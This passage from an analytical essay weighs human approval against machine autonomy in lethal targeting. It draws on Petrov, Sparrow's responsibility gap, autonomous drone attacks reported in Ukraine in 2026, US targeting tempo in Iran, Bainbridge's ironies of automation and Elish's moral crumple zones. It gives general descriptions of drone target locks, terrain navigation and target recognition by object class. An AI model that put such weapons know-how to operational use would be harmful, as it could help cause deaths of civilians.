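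The case for human judgement is stronger when software keeps working but gives a wrong answer. The classic example is Stanislav Petrov, who on 26 September 1983 was the officer in charge of Serpukhov-15, a Soviet bunker that monitored satellites for signs of a nuclear attack. Sweeney (2022), in *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound*, recounts how the system reported five American missiles, one after another.

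Petrov decided in under five minutes that the alarm was false, and he reported a malfunction instead of an attack. The system had already alerted the general staff automatically, according to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, although people often say that he refused to report the alarm. He later explained that nobody starts a war with only five missiles. He also knew that the system had flaws, although he described his decision as partly a gut feeling. According to RFE/RL, a satellite had mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for a launch, and the program that should have filtered out such reflections had failed.

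Petrov's response shows how a human safeguard should work. Dozens of automatic checks had missed the error, but Petrov understood how the system could fail and drew on knowledge about war that its designers had not built into the alarm. This gave him reason to doubt the warning without having to detect missiles independently.

One case shows that a person can catch such an error, but not how often people do. Suppose a warning system gives a false alarm on one night in 1,000, and a real attack would come on one night in 100,000. Only about one alarm in 100 would be real. An officer who dismissed every alarm without thinking would be right about 99 times out of 100, and disastrously wrong the other time. Nobody has ever launched such an attack, so the historical record can't show whether Petrov used good judgement or would have dismissed any alarm. A different officer in his place might have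 reported an attack. In an interview quoted by Russia Matters, Petrov said that foreigners exaggerated his heroism and that he had been "in the right place at the right moment".

The case may also become outdated. A programmer could have written a rule that a first strike is unlikely to involve only five missiles, and modern AI models can apply that kind of general knowledge without one. A second opinion that doesn't share the first system's faults will remain useful, but it no longer has to come from a person, as it did in 1983.

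### Someone must answer for a death

The remaining argument is that the laws of war and of policing impose duties on people, regardless of whether people or machines make fewer mistakes. NATO's principles for military AI require clear human responsibility, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) argues in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that international law fits killing by machines poorly because it governs human decision-making.

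Sparrow's paper contains the best-known version of the argument, which philosophers call the responsibility gap. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Its targeting works correctly, and it has reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be a burden, but they don't justify the killing. Prosecutors would charge a pilot who did this with a war crime, and Sparrow asks whom they should charge when the aircraft made the decision.

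Prosecutors could charge the programmers when an autonomous weapon attacks the wrong targets. But if the programmers warned the buyer that this might happen, the buyer accepted the risk. And if the weapon learns from experience, its makers can't predict or control everything it does. Sparrow compares holding them responsible to holding parents responsible for what their children do after leaving home.

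The commander who launched the weapon could be charged. Armies already hold commanders responsible for shells that land in the wrong place. Sparrow thinks this is fair when a weapon is merely unpredictable, but unfair when it really chooses its own targets, because the commander did not control the choice.

Sparrow argues that trying and punishing the machine itself would make sense only if it could suffer in a way that would move us to sympathy. A machine like that would deserve the concern we owe to human soldiers, so sending it to war in their place would achieve nothing. He says child soldiers pose a similar difficulty today, because they act for themselves but can't bear full responsibility for what they do.

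The argument also depends on the premise that a war can be just only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it. Sparrow regards this as the least respect we owe an enemy. Relatives are also entitled to know who killed their family members and why. It would follow that using such weapons is wrong, however accurate they are.

The argument does not apply to all autonomous weapons, because Sparrow exempts those that resemble long-range artillery. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. According to Digital Trends' *Autonomous AI drones are now killing humans, and there's no going back*, its operators had programmed it to fly towards a petrol station, where software selected the exact object to hit, probably propane tanks. It missed and exploded nearby. In Jacobin's interview *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), Sparrow doubted that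 the drone was fully autonomous, since people had chosen the petrol station and the kind of target. If he is right, there is no responsibility gap in this case, because the people who sent the drone are responsible for the deaths.

Several writers think armies could close the responsibility gap even for more advanced weapons. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, points out that the chain of command already divides responsibility among people at different levels. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person of high standing could accept responsibility in advance, as if signing a blank cheque. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects the idea that autonomous weapons are wrong in principle, and its author has said elsewhere that there are no killer robots, "just us".

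These replies show that someone can always be made to answer, but not that the person deserves the blame. A general who signs for ten thousand strikes in advance has agreed to take the punishment but has not considered any of the deaths. Goldfarb and Lindsay warn that when judgement is spread across an organisation, no one is responsible because everyone is. Schwarz (2026), in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, adds that responsibility means answering to another human being, so a weapon can comply with the law without settling the moral question.

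Putting a person in the loop doesn't automatically settle who is to blame when something goes wrong. Sparrow notes that a fighter pilot may rely on a computer to label other aircraft as friends or enemies. If the label is wrong, it is unclear how far to blame the pilot, who may be in what critics call a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a failure that was mostly the machine's.

A serious objection to this case comes from Kherson, in southern Ukraine, where clear human responsibility has done little to protect civilians. Slugger O'Toole's *Why a treaty on ‘killer robots’ would not stop ‘human safaris’…* (2026) describes how a Russian drone flown by a human operator pursued a 52-year-old street trader through a market on 4 August 2026. He held up some garlic to its camera to show that he was selling vegetables, but the drone exploded anyway. A UN inquiry found that such attacks had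 killed nearly 150 civilians in ten months and amounted to the crime against humanity of murder. Ukrainian prosecutors have named ten suspects but have no realistic way to bring them to court. Human control makes it possible to punish someone, but the threat of punishment deters little if the operators' own government supports the attacks and no court can reach them.

### The order that Ramos gave

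Ramos opens his essay with a mistake of his own. In August 2009 his platoon was twenty hours into a battle in the mountains of Khost, in eastern Afghanistan, when radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking his patrol and closing in. His snipers reported movement, his machine-gun team confirmed it, and he authorised them to fire. They fired at the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded, one of whom nearly lost his sight. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

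The story counts against his claim that people perform better. He was an experienced leader with elite troops, air support and good communications, and his men had the advantage of being there. He still failed to prevent an attack on his own side, in just the kind of fighting that he thinks machines can't handle. On its own, the story gives no reason to prefer human judgement, though it also doesn't show that a machine would have done better, since he had none to compare.

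Ramos concedes that software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but he objects to letting it make the decision. By his account, though, all his sources agreed. Software could have helped only if it had data those sources lacked, such as the position of every Ranger. Otherwise, it might have given him another report of enemy movement and made him more certain of his mistaken conclusion.

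The story is much better evidence for the principle. The wounded men could learn who had given the order and what he had known at the time. Ramos could explain his reasoning, accept the consequences and use the incident to teach others seventeen years later. An officer who had released an autonomous weapon on that ridge could have accepted responsibility only for releasing it, and could not have explained why it fired at those men.

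### Deciding even when the machine does better

Even if machines come to make fewer mistakes than soldiers, defenders of the principle can argue that accuracy isn't the only thing that matters. *Crimes of Dispassion* points out that colonial wars, ethnic cleansing and genocide involved systematic violence. A machine that never panics is therefore an improvement only if the people directing it have decent aims.

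People can also refuse orders. Roth, in *AI weapons systems are already here*, recalls that the Egyptian president Hosni Mubarak fell after the army made clear that it would not fire on protesters. Autonomous weapons would not have refused. This is a serious argument for keeping people in armies and police forces, and it would hold even if the machines never misidentified anyone. But it depends on people being willing to refuse, unlike the drone operators in Kherson.

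Some people support human control because of the kind of country they want to live in. The Washington Examiner column *Should a robot decide who dies on the battlefield?* supports a law requiring meaningful human control, along with protection for soldiers whose consciences forbid them to use autonomous weapons. For five years, the law would also require forces to verify targets identified by AI against a source that doesn't use AI. This would improve performance too, by giving the person deciding some independent information.

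Following this principle could still lead to more civilian deaths. Suppose that trained crews wrongly killed five civilians in every hundred strikes and a machine wrongly killed three. Insisting on the crews would then mean two more civilian deaths per hundred strikes, which some people would accept in return for having a person answer for each death. If the figures were fifty and three, the choice would be very hard to defend to the families of the forty-seven additional people killed. It seems more reasonable to give human decision a great deal of weight than to treat it as an absolute rule.

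However much weight the principle deserves, it requires a person who actually decides. Someone who approves every target on a screen without examining it doesn't make the strikes more accurate, and can't explain a death beyond what the machine's output shows.

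## The case for letting machines decide without human approval

Requiring approval when nobody has time to think about it adds delay without adding judgement. Supporters of autonomous weapons argue that forces should then drop the approval and either have a person supervise the machine or rely on limits set beforehand. They also say that jamming can make approval impossible, that operators die because they have to work near the front, that enemies won't wait, and that soldiers make terrible mistakes too. Some of these arguments support little more than missile defence, while others, if they are right, would support sending armed machines into a town.

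### Missiles and swarms

A missile that skims the sea stays below a ship's horizon until it is close. If the radar detects it 25 kilometres away and it flies at 300 metres a second, the crew has 83 seconds before it hits. At three times that speed, they have 28. The crew needs part of that time to identify the missile, and the ship's own weapon takes part of it to aim, fire and fire again after a miss.

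Armed forces have used automatic air defences for more than 20 years, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science research office, which cites an estimate that 89 countries have them. Britain, for example, has Phalanx, a radar-guided gun. Such systems can go badly wrong, as when American Patriot batteries shot down allied aircraft in 2003. But where a person would certainly be too slow to respond, the only alternative to using them is to have no defence.

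With swarms, the difficulty is the number of drones. Suppose 60 attack drones approach a power station, three minutes pass between detection and impact, and an operator needs 15 seconds to approve each interception. One operator can approve 12, and the other 48 drones get through. Unlike with a fast missile, adding staff could help, since five operators could in theory approve all 60 interceptions. But few armies can keep five people waiting at every power station. The Cipher Brief argues that requiring approval for every interception in a mass attack can lead to more deaths than letting a supervised system fire under preset rules.

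Air defence is also the easiest place to trust a machine. An incoming drone carries nobody, and few harmless objects fly where it does. If the interceptor picks the wrong drone, it usually destroys only that drone.

In attack, speed is more often an advantage than a necessity. The British Army has tested ASGARD, a network that uses AI to find targets and suggest weapons to use against them. *UK crossing the line as it implements use of AI* (2025), by Drone Wars UK, which campaigns against such systems, quotes the head of the army as claiming that a process that once took hours or days now takes seconds or minutes. If so, the army has already saved most of the time while keeping a human in the loop. An enemy gun may move during an hour's delay, but it will rarely get away in the thirty seconds someone takes to look at the picture.

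### Flying without a radio link

A piloted drone sends video to its operator and receives steering commands by radio. Jammers drown out these signals, often in the last seconds of an attack, when the drone is low and close to the enemy. A drone with no autonomy then usually misses or crashes.

The common remedy is a target lock. The operator marks a vehicle in the picture, and software on the drone follows that patch of the image from frame to frame, steering to keep it in the centre. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), the exiled Russian outlet's summary of New York Times reporting, states that armies had until then used machine vision at scale only for this final stage of an attack. The drone will not break off if a child walks up to the vehicle, but nobody can recall an artillery shell either, and in both cases a person chose the target.

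Other software replaces satellite navigation, which the enemy can also jam. Russia's V2U drone navigates by comparing live camera images with stored photographs of the terrain, according to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*. Such software can guide a drone to the right area without choosing a target.

A drone that chooses its own targets needs software that recognises classes of object. Developers train the software on thousands of images with labels such as "military truck" or "person". In flight, it scores objects in the camera image against those classes, and the drone attacks one that scores highly enough. Ukraine's Saker Scout can recognise and attack preset classes of military target, according to the Greek news report *Το αμφιλεγόμενο σχέδιο του βρετανικού στρατού για την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (in.gr, 2026).

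| What the drone does alone | A person has chosen | Software chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Holds a lock | The individual target | How to steer the last stretch |
| Picks an aim point | The site | Which object at the site to hit |
| Searches an area | The area and the classes of target | Every individual target |

Jamming is an excellent reason to let a drone lock onto a target that someone has already chosen, because otherwise losing the link would prevent the strike. It is a weaker reason to let a drone search for its own target. If nobody had chosen a target when the link failed, the drone can abandon the mission. The Cipher Brief puts the cost of a one-way attack drone as low as $400, so losing one matters little unless troops are depending on the strike. Both armies in Ukraine also steer some drones through a thin optical cable, which jammers can't affect, although the cable limits their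 range.

### Operators as targets

The case is more urgent for Ukraine because Russia targets drone operators, so keeping them near the front means that some will die. The Cipher Brief reports that Rubicon, an elite Russian drone unit, has been attacking Ukrainian forces well behind the front since 2024, and that one brigade lost up to 70% of its drone operators in a single week. Wounded soldiers wait one to three days for evacuation, so people lose limbs to injuries that doctors could easily have treated. Front-line units have 50% to 60% of the soldiers they should have, and some have only 30%.

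But an operator can leave the front and still decide whether to use force. Ukraine's near-term goal is to let people fly drones from anywhere in the country. In late 2025, its armed ground robots held front-line positions for 45 days while operators controlled them from safe locations.

Remote control works only while the link does, and each machine still needs one person's attention. An army with half its soldiers missing would like one person to run twenty drones, and under heavy jamming it may be unable to reach any of them. Danger, jamming and the shortage of people therefore make a much stronger case together than any of them does alone. Mykhailo Fedorov, as defence minister, wanted to remove operators from the battlefield, and Ukraine's ultimate objective is full autonomy.

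### Two autonomous attacks reported in 2026

On 10 June, New Scientist reported that fully autonomous drones had killed soldiers for the first time, in a test about two years earlier. Its source was Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, head of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, who spoke at an event at Ukraine's embassy in London. According to a Polish account, OKO.press' *(Mroczna) przyszłość już tu jest* (2026), he said that a unit had launched ten drones near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. The drones flew three to five kilometres towards the front and switched to a "Terminator mode", in which software looked for and attacked people, buildings and vehicles. The unit had no contact with the drones after that.

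The evidence is thin. No video shows the attacks. Piloted drones sent afterwards found several dead soldiers and a wrecked truck, and the unit concluded that the autonomous drones had hit them. *Potrjeno* (2026), a Slovenian report, states that Kokhanovskyy was not there and that he said the drones did not come from his company. It adds that the scene looked much like those ordinary attack drones leave. That is consistent with his story, but ordinary drones, which kill soldiers on that front all the time, could also have killed these men.

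Even if the account is accurate, it doesn't show that the software could tell targets apart. Kokhanovskyy said the unit knew everything in the area would be dead, so the safeguard was the belief that only enemies were there.

The attack that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July has better evidence behind it. The New York Times reported on 24 August that the drone had been fully autonomous, relying on Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators who had examined wreckage. According to Meduza's summary of their findings, the group of about six drones had cameras but no antennas, and none was transmitting. Investigators found small Nvidia computers inside. The one in the drone that struck the city was unencrypted, so they could read its stored images of the terrain and the code that listed the kinds of object the drone would attack.

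Only the target-recognition code indicates that the Russian drone that killed civilians chose what to hit, and the public has to take Ukrainian experts' word for what the code contains. The drone's lack of an antenna shows only that nobody was steering it, since a missile flying to fixed coordinates needs no antenna either. Its small computer could have been there just for navigation. Reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, not the wreckage of this one. Nvidia confirmed from the photographs that they showed its product, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*. Ukraine has an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons, but the physical evidence makes its account credible.

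The deaths are weaker evidence about machine judgement than the headlines suggested. Russian operators had chosen a petrol station in a city as the target, and the software only had to find the propane tanks. The software seems to have failed at flying, because the drone could not get round a nearby building. A pilot with live video might have avoided the building, then hit the station and killed more people. Digi24's *În câțiva ani, vom trăi ca în filmul Terminatorul*, a Romanian report, notes that such drones may be more precise than those that fly to preset coordinates. Greater precision would reduce mistakes, but it would not protect civilians whom the operators are willing to kill.

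Ukraine's own position is less clear. Officials at the London event said that Ukraine bans the use of AI for the final decision to attack, according to *Potrjeno*. Fedorov, who has since left office, said that Ukrainian forces were testing systems in Russian-annexed Crimea that select targets independently. Nobody has reported deaths from those tests. The two statements are compatible if the ban covers only attacks on people, as part of the Slovenian report suggests, and the tests target only equipment.

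### Frightened soldiers and patient machines

The arguments so far are that people are too slow, too far away or too few. Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, makes the more ambitious claim that machines could obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, though not perfectly. Soldiers get frightened, angry and exhausted, and they see what they expect to see. A robot has no life to protect, so it can hold its fire until it has clearly identified the target, even if waiting gets it destroyed. Arkin proposed giving armed robots a separate program that would block any attack that broke the rules.

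Extending the calculation about the lorry and the rocket launcher shows how much the instinct to survive might matter. Suppose a soldier sees a figure in a doorway, and killing a civilian (*L*) is ten times as bad as killing an enemy fighter (*G*) is good. Someone in no danger should again be about 91% sure before firing. A soldier in danger also has to count *D*, the loss if a fighter survives and shoots him, which lowers the threshold to *L* / (*G* + *D* + *L*). If *G* is 1, *L* is 10 and *D* is 9, the threshold is 50%. A soldier who fires at 60% may be reasoning soundly about his own situation, but he will kill many more civilians than a machine that waits until it is 91% sure.

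This is the best argument for putting machines in dangerous places, but it does not depend on the machine making the decision. A person flying a drone from another city is in no danger from the doorway either, so *D* is zero for that person too. Autonomy adds freedom from tiredness, anger and malice. Those matter even when the operator is safe, as the Russian operator was when he pursued a street trader through a market in Kherson. A robot with Arkin's blocking program would not have attacked the man, but an army that encourages such attacks would not install the program.

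At least one sceptic has changed his mind about whether software can apply the law. David Omand, a former head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, chaired a commission in 2014 that doubted whether autonomous weapons could distinguish civilians from fighters or judge proportionality. He now thinks AI can weigh what a human drone operator weighs, including whether the target is legitimate and whether civilians will die, according to Vesti.bg's *Роботи с морал?*, a Bulgarian report of his interview with The Guardian. He would still keep a human "on the loop", meaning a supervisor who can step in. That condition is sensible, but it can't be met when a drone has lost its communications link.

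Queen Mary University of London's *Britain’s plan for defence AI risks the ethical and legal integrity* argues that precise, dispassionate weapons can erode moral restraint, and disputes the idea that they make war more humane. If machines halved the number of civilians killed per strike but commanders ordered three times as many strikes, for example, civilian deaths would rise by 50 percent.

### Keeping up with the enemy

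In May 2026 the British armed forces minister, Al Carns, told the Financial Times that there must be a human in the loop but that forces must be able to remove the person when required, "because our adversaries won’t care about having a human in the loop". The blog post *Lethal strikes without human approval* (2026) reproduces the passage and the newspaper's report that some officials want human involvement to be optional.

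According to in.gr, Carns denied contradicting official policy and said that some British missiles could already find and attack targets with limited human intervention. He has a point, since a person can satisfy the 2022 policy by setting limits before launch. But making human involvement optional would go beyond that policy and require a new one.

British spending fits the direction he described. *The Defence Investment Plan* (UK Ministry of Defence, 2026) commits more than £5 billion to autonomous systems over four years, including armed ground vehicles, naval vessels and jets that fly alongside crewed fighters. Another £1.8 billion will pay for a Digital Targeting Web to connect sensors, decision-makers and weapons and speed up decisions about how to destroy identified targets. ASGARD is the army's part of the web.

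The budget doesn't determine who will approve a strike. A vessel can navigate by itself and still need human permission to fire. With ASGARD, however, removing the person may require little more than a change of settings. Drone Wars UK cites press reports that the system could technically run without human oversight, and that insiders did not rule this out if legal and ethical views changed. According to Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026), Britain has replaced its prime minister, and its defence secretary twice, since Carns spoke. His remarks may therefore not reflect what the present government wants.

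The United States is reorganising its forces around the same idea. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth launched Project Agincourt, a one-year effort to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under an Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent reports that the Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027. According to the National Law Review, the president can create the command himself, but the Senate must confirm its four-star commander, and the special budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants may need legislation. The Army has also ordered faster work on autonomous artillery, combat vehicles and reconnaissance, for delivery by the 2028 financial year.

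The command's official mission includes "winning the cost exchange", meaning making the enemy spend more on destroying American weapons than the Pentagon spends on building them. Cheap drones help with that, but training a pilot for each one would cancel much of the saving. The command therefore has a financial reason to want fewer people per drone, even if no enemy uses autonomous weapons. Directive 3000.09 would still apply to whatever the command buys, at least until the Pentagon revises it.

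Hegseth named the project after the 1415 battle in which English longbowmen beat a larger French army, though Vincent points out that France went on to win the war.

The argument from competition is the weakest of these, because it would justify anything an enemy was willing to do. It also depends on autonomous weapons fighting better than piloted ones, which neither of the reported attacks shows. If Russia sends more autonomous drones, Ukraine will need faster interceptors, but it won't necessarily need drones that hunt for people.

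### From open water to a town

The same software can be acceptable in one place and disastrous in another, depending on how many civilian vehicles are nearby. Suppose it recognises 95% of military trucks and mistakes 1% of civilian trucks for military ones. On a stretch of front with 10 military and 10 civilian trucks, it would select on average 9.5 military trucks and 0.1 civilian ones, so about one attack in 100 would be wrong. Around a town with 10 military and 1,000 civilian trucks, it would select on average 9.5 military trucks and 10 civilian ones, so more than half of the attacks would be wrong.

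People are harder to identify as targets than lorries. A camera can recognise a person, but whether that person is a fighter, a farmer or a soldier trying to surrender may depend on something the camera can't see. One way round this is to declare that anyone in a certain area is a target. POST describes fixed guns that can automatically aim and fire at approaching people or vehicles. Israel has used them on its borders, and South Korea has run trials. Like the drones near Bakhmut, a gun that fired by itself would avoid shooting innocent people only if none came within range. Even in a minefield, that could change within hours, for example if a shepherd came looking for a goat at dusk.

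Limits set in advance also work only if the weapon behaves as it did in tests. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* warns that some future weapons may keep learning after they enter service, and that an enemy could feed them misleading data. A commander would then be vouching for a weapon based on tests done before it changed.

The need for speed justifies letting machines act without approval mainly against missiles and drones, and jamming justifies letting a drone finish an attack that a person chose. Neither justifies letting a machine search a town for people to kill. Danger to operators is a reason to move them away from the fighting. Arkin's is the only argument that autonomous weapons would kill fewer civilians, so it is the only one that could justify using them among civilians.

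A fair test of that promise would compare the machine with a rested operator who is out of danger and has the same cameras and recognition software, not just with a terrified soldier in a doorway. An army could run the autonomous mode in the background during real missions, with its weapons disconnected, and record every target it would have attacked. Investigators could then compare those targets with the operators' choices and with later evidence about the people on the ground. They would need to do this in towns as well as on empty stretches of front, and to count the people whom both the machine and the operator had wrongly selected.

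## The case that human approval is often a formality

Some critics want people to control machines but doubt that requiring a person's final approval achieves this. They argue that the person has too little practice, time or information to do more than agree. *AI at war in Iran* (Harding, 2026) reports the fear that approving targets will become "a mere formality", alongside Admiral Cooper's assurance that a human always makes the final decision. Both could be true, because a person who approves every proposed target is still making the final decision.

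*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy report from ARI, argues that automation bias, shrinking time to decide, and the gap between machine speed and human thought turn supervision into rubber-stamping. This claim is about people "on the loop", who monitor a system and can intervene. Putting them "in the loop", where they must approve each action, offers some protection, but not much if approving has become a habit.

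### The tasks that automation leaves to people

The argument is older than modern AI. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about industrial plants where computers had taken over the routine control of machinery. Designers automated the work because they thought operators were unreliable, but they left operators the tasks they could not work out how to automate, usually watching the system and taking over when it failed.

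Ironically, the routine work had kept operators in practice. Someone who only watches a process for years loses skill, but has to take over when something has gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual. Bainbridge worried that the first people to monitor automated plants were relying on skills from years of manual work, which their successors would never acquire. Similarly, a recruit who has only ever accepted or rejected Maven's yellow boxes may miss an error that an analyst who once searched drone video frame by frame might notice.

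Operators also need to know what has just been happening. Bainbridge describes plant operators who arrived up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. A supervisor who has to stop an autonomous weapon at ten seconds' notice has no time to do that.

According to Bainbridge, even highly motivated people can keep their attention for only about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can take over the monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, since people can copy out figures without taking them in. An officer can likewise tick a box to confirm a check without paying attention to what they are confirming.

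Bainbridge's most serious objection is that monitoring a computer can be "an impossible task" even for an alert and skilled operator. If the computer decides faster than a person and takes more into account, the operator can't check in real time that it is following its rules correctly, and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. But the designers installed the computer because they thought human judgement was inadequate for that decision.

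She was reasoning from studies of industrial operators, not testing soldiers, and some of her points fit targeting better than others. Staff in a busy headquarters have more to do than watch an uneventful screen. They get plenty of practice at approving targets but little at finding them unaided, and lack of time is a more pressing problem for them.

### A thousand targets in a day

US forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. Former officials cited in O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) suggest that the people behind the targeting systems may be unable to keep up.

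The military has not published the number of reviewers. Tech Brew reports a claim that about 20 people can now do targeting work that took 2,000 in 2003. If 20 people each spent a full 12-hour shift reviewing targets, they would have a combined 14.4 minutes for each of 1,000 targets. If an intelligence analyst, a weapons specialist and a lawyer must all examine each target, each of them would have less than five minutes. If the commander on duty must also approve every target, the commander would have 86 seconds for each.

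The same calculation works for other rates. A European general told The Economist that his side was moving from ten targets a day to 300 and hoped to reach 3,000 (*Intelligence software led to military targeting machines*).

| Targets a day | One reviewer examines each target | Three reviewers examine each target | The commander on duty approves every target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24 hours | 8 hours each | 2 hours 24 minutes |
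| 300 | 48 minutes | 16 minutes each | 4 minutes 48 seconds |
| 1,000 | 14 minutes 24 seconds | 4 minutes 48 seconds each | 86 seconds |
| 3,000 | 4 minutes 48 seconds | 1 minute 36 seconds each | 29 seconds |

The first day of the American campaign in Iran was exceptional. After three weeks, the pace had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to CSIS figures in Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026).

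The calculation also leaves out work done before the war. The Economist describes an American database of thousands of possible targets, with lists of schools and hospitals not to strike, and an Israeli "target bank" of similar size. The Israeli military said it had spent thousands of hours with the Americans building such a bank, according to Hvylya's *1,000 Targets in 24 Hours*, a Ukrainian summary of Washington Post reporting. Spread over thousands of targets, that time could come to anything from a quarter of an hour to several hours each.

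However, preparing in advance gives each target more attention only if the force uses the extra time for checking. Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir, said in an interview excerpted in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026) that 50 to 100 people took six months to plan about 1,000 targets for the 2003 Iraq war. For the war on Iran, he said, one person did the same work for twice as many targets in two weeks. If that person worked twelve hours every day, each target got about five minutes. Palantir sells the software, so Sankar has a reason to exaggerate, and other people may have checked the targets afterwards. But if he is right, the force started earlier and still spent very little human time on each target.

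Early checks also go out of date. An Israeli analyst told The Economist that when strikes in Gaza killed civilians, it was often because Hamas had left a building and families had moved in. Someone approving an old target therefore has to find out what has changed since the last check. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) argues that in Iran the military selected targets faster than people could validate the data behind them.

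A radar station in a desert needs less attention than a flat in a city, and one judgement may cover several targets inside the same base. But reviewers also spend time on candidates they reject. If they had to examine 1,500 candidates to find 1,000 targets, the average time available for each would fall from 14.4 minutes to 9.6. These averages measure how much time reviewers could have spent, not how carefully they looked. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the London defence institute RUSI, concludes that the degree of human oversight in Iran remains unclear.

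In *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*, Hill and Gerras, who teach at the US Army War College, compare overloaded people to the television character who stuffs chocolates into her hat when the conveyor belt speeds up and she can't wrap them fast enough. An officer who can't keep up might clear the queue by approving forty targets as a single package, accepting recommendations without the required checks, or changing the software's settings so that fewer decisions need approval. Officers who approve packages are effectively supervising from on the loop, even if the force still describes them as in the loop.

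Hill and Gerras conclude that high-intensity war will require machines with more authority. That follows if the staff can't slow the pace of decisions, as when missiles are approaching a ship, but in a planned bombing campaign commanders choose the pace. If the Americans had struck 300 targets on the first day instead of 1,000, they might have lost some surprise, but they would have had more than three times as long for each one.

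### Reasoning that nobody can inspect

More time helps only if reviewers have something to examine. The objection that an operator can't check an opaque model's reasoning became prominent in 2026. The neuroscientist Uri Maoz made it in an essay discussed in *Measure What the Machine Does, Not What It Means*. He considers the debate over humans in the loop a comforting distraction from an "intention gap" between an AI system's calculations and the people relying on them.

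A neural network labels an image using a very large number of numerical settings, which it adjusted during training. No single setting corresponds to a reason that an operator could read. Suppose most of the rocket launchers in the training images stood in muddy clearings. The model may then label a farm lorry as a launcher because of the mud, but the analyst sees only a blurred vehicle and a score of 95%. A chatbot could supply a written explanation, but this may not describe how the model reached its answer.

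Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to find such faults. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), which argues for meaningful human control, cites the legal scholar Ashley Deeks on the "double black box", in which government secrecy surrounds software that is already opaque. Bainbridge proposed a partial remedy in 1983: if operators must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, it should use methods and a pace they can follow, even if this is less efficient. Today's image-recognition models do not meet that condition.

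*Measure What the Machine Does, Not What It Means* replies that people should judge a system by its behaviour. This is reasonable up to a point. Airline passengers don't need to follow an autopilot's calculations, because engineers have tested it extensively. But a test that finds a model right 95% of the time in certain conditions doesn't show whether the model is right about the vehicle on the screen.

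To catch a model's mistake, an analyst needs evidence that the model didn't use, such as a new image from another angle or a report from someone nearby. With that evidence, the analyst doesn't need to know why the model made the mistake. Without it, as Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* points out, the operator faces the same gaps in information as the system and can process far less data. A model's opacity is therefore most dangerous when its output is hard to check independently. A reviewer can look at a building again, but may have no other evidence to test a prediction, based on phone records, that a man belongs to an armed group.

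### Rules that make flawed systems acceptable

A rule may do harm if people can't do the checking it assigns to them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policies on public bodies' use of algorithms. Some prohibit decisions made solely by a machine, while others require that officials be free to override it or be meaningfully involved. Green argues that all these approaches assume people can oversee algorithms, when the evidence suggests they can't.

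His second criticism is that such policies legitimise flawed systems. If a police force wants to buy software that makes too many mistakes, it can answer critics by promising that an officer will check every result. The promise makes the purchase acceptable, although nobody has shown that officers can find the mistakes. If a mistake gets through, the force and the vendor can both blame the officer. Green's example is a false face match in Detroit that led to a wrongful arrest, which was then blamed on the human investigation.

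Green would require an institution to justify a system before using it. An agency would first have to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision and produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review this justification and could reject it. Before deploying the software, the police force would have to test whether its officers notice false matches. If the officers missed them, adding "a trained officer makes the final decision" to the policy would not be enough.

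Green's proposal suits police forces better than armies, which can't publish everything about their targeting software. The nearest military equivalent is the Pentagon's senior review of autonomous weapons, but that review is secret and excludes decision-support systems such as Maven. Institutional approval can also become a formality if officials sign whatever the vendor sends them. The proposal is still an improvement, because officials considering a purchase have months to examine the evidence, while an operator may have minutes.

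### Who gets the blame

Defenders of human control want someone to answer for each death, but *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) shows how the wrong person can end up doing so. Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who takes the blame for a system he barely controlled. A car's crumple zone protects the driver in a crash, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation.

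One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear power station. Workers trying to clear a blocked pipe accidentally stopped water flowing through part of the cooling system. The reactor shut down automatically, but a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level around the core, so operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they switched off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the core melted.

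Newspapers reported human error as the main cause. The operators had made a disastrous mistake, but designers had given them misleading instruments, and managers had ignored earlier trouble with blocked filters. An officer who approves a wrong target after 86 seconds could be in a similar position, because the officer's name is on the approval but other people chose the software, the number of reviewers and the pace of the campaign.

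Operators can still deserve blame under Elish's concept. Someone who had an hour to decide, a clear photograph of a school and the authority to refuse would deserve much of the blame for approving a strike on it. Investigators need to establish what the operator could have known and done, and then ask the same about the people who designed the system and set the schedule.

### Whether the fault can be corrected

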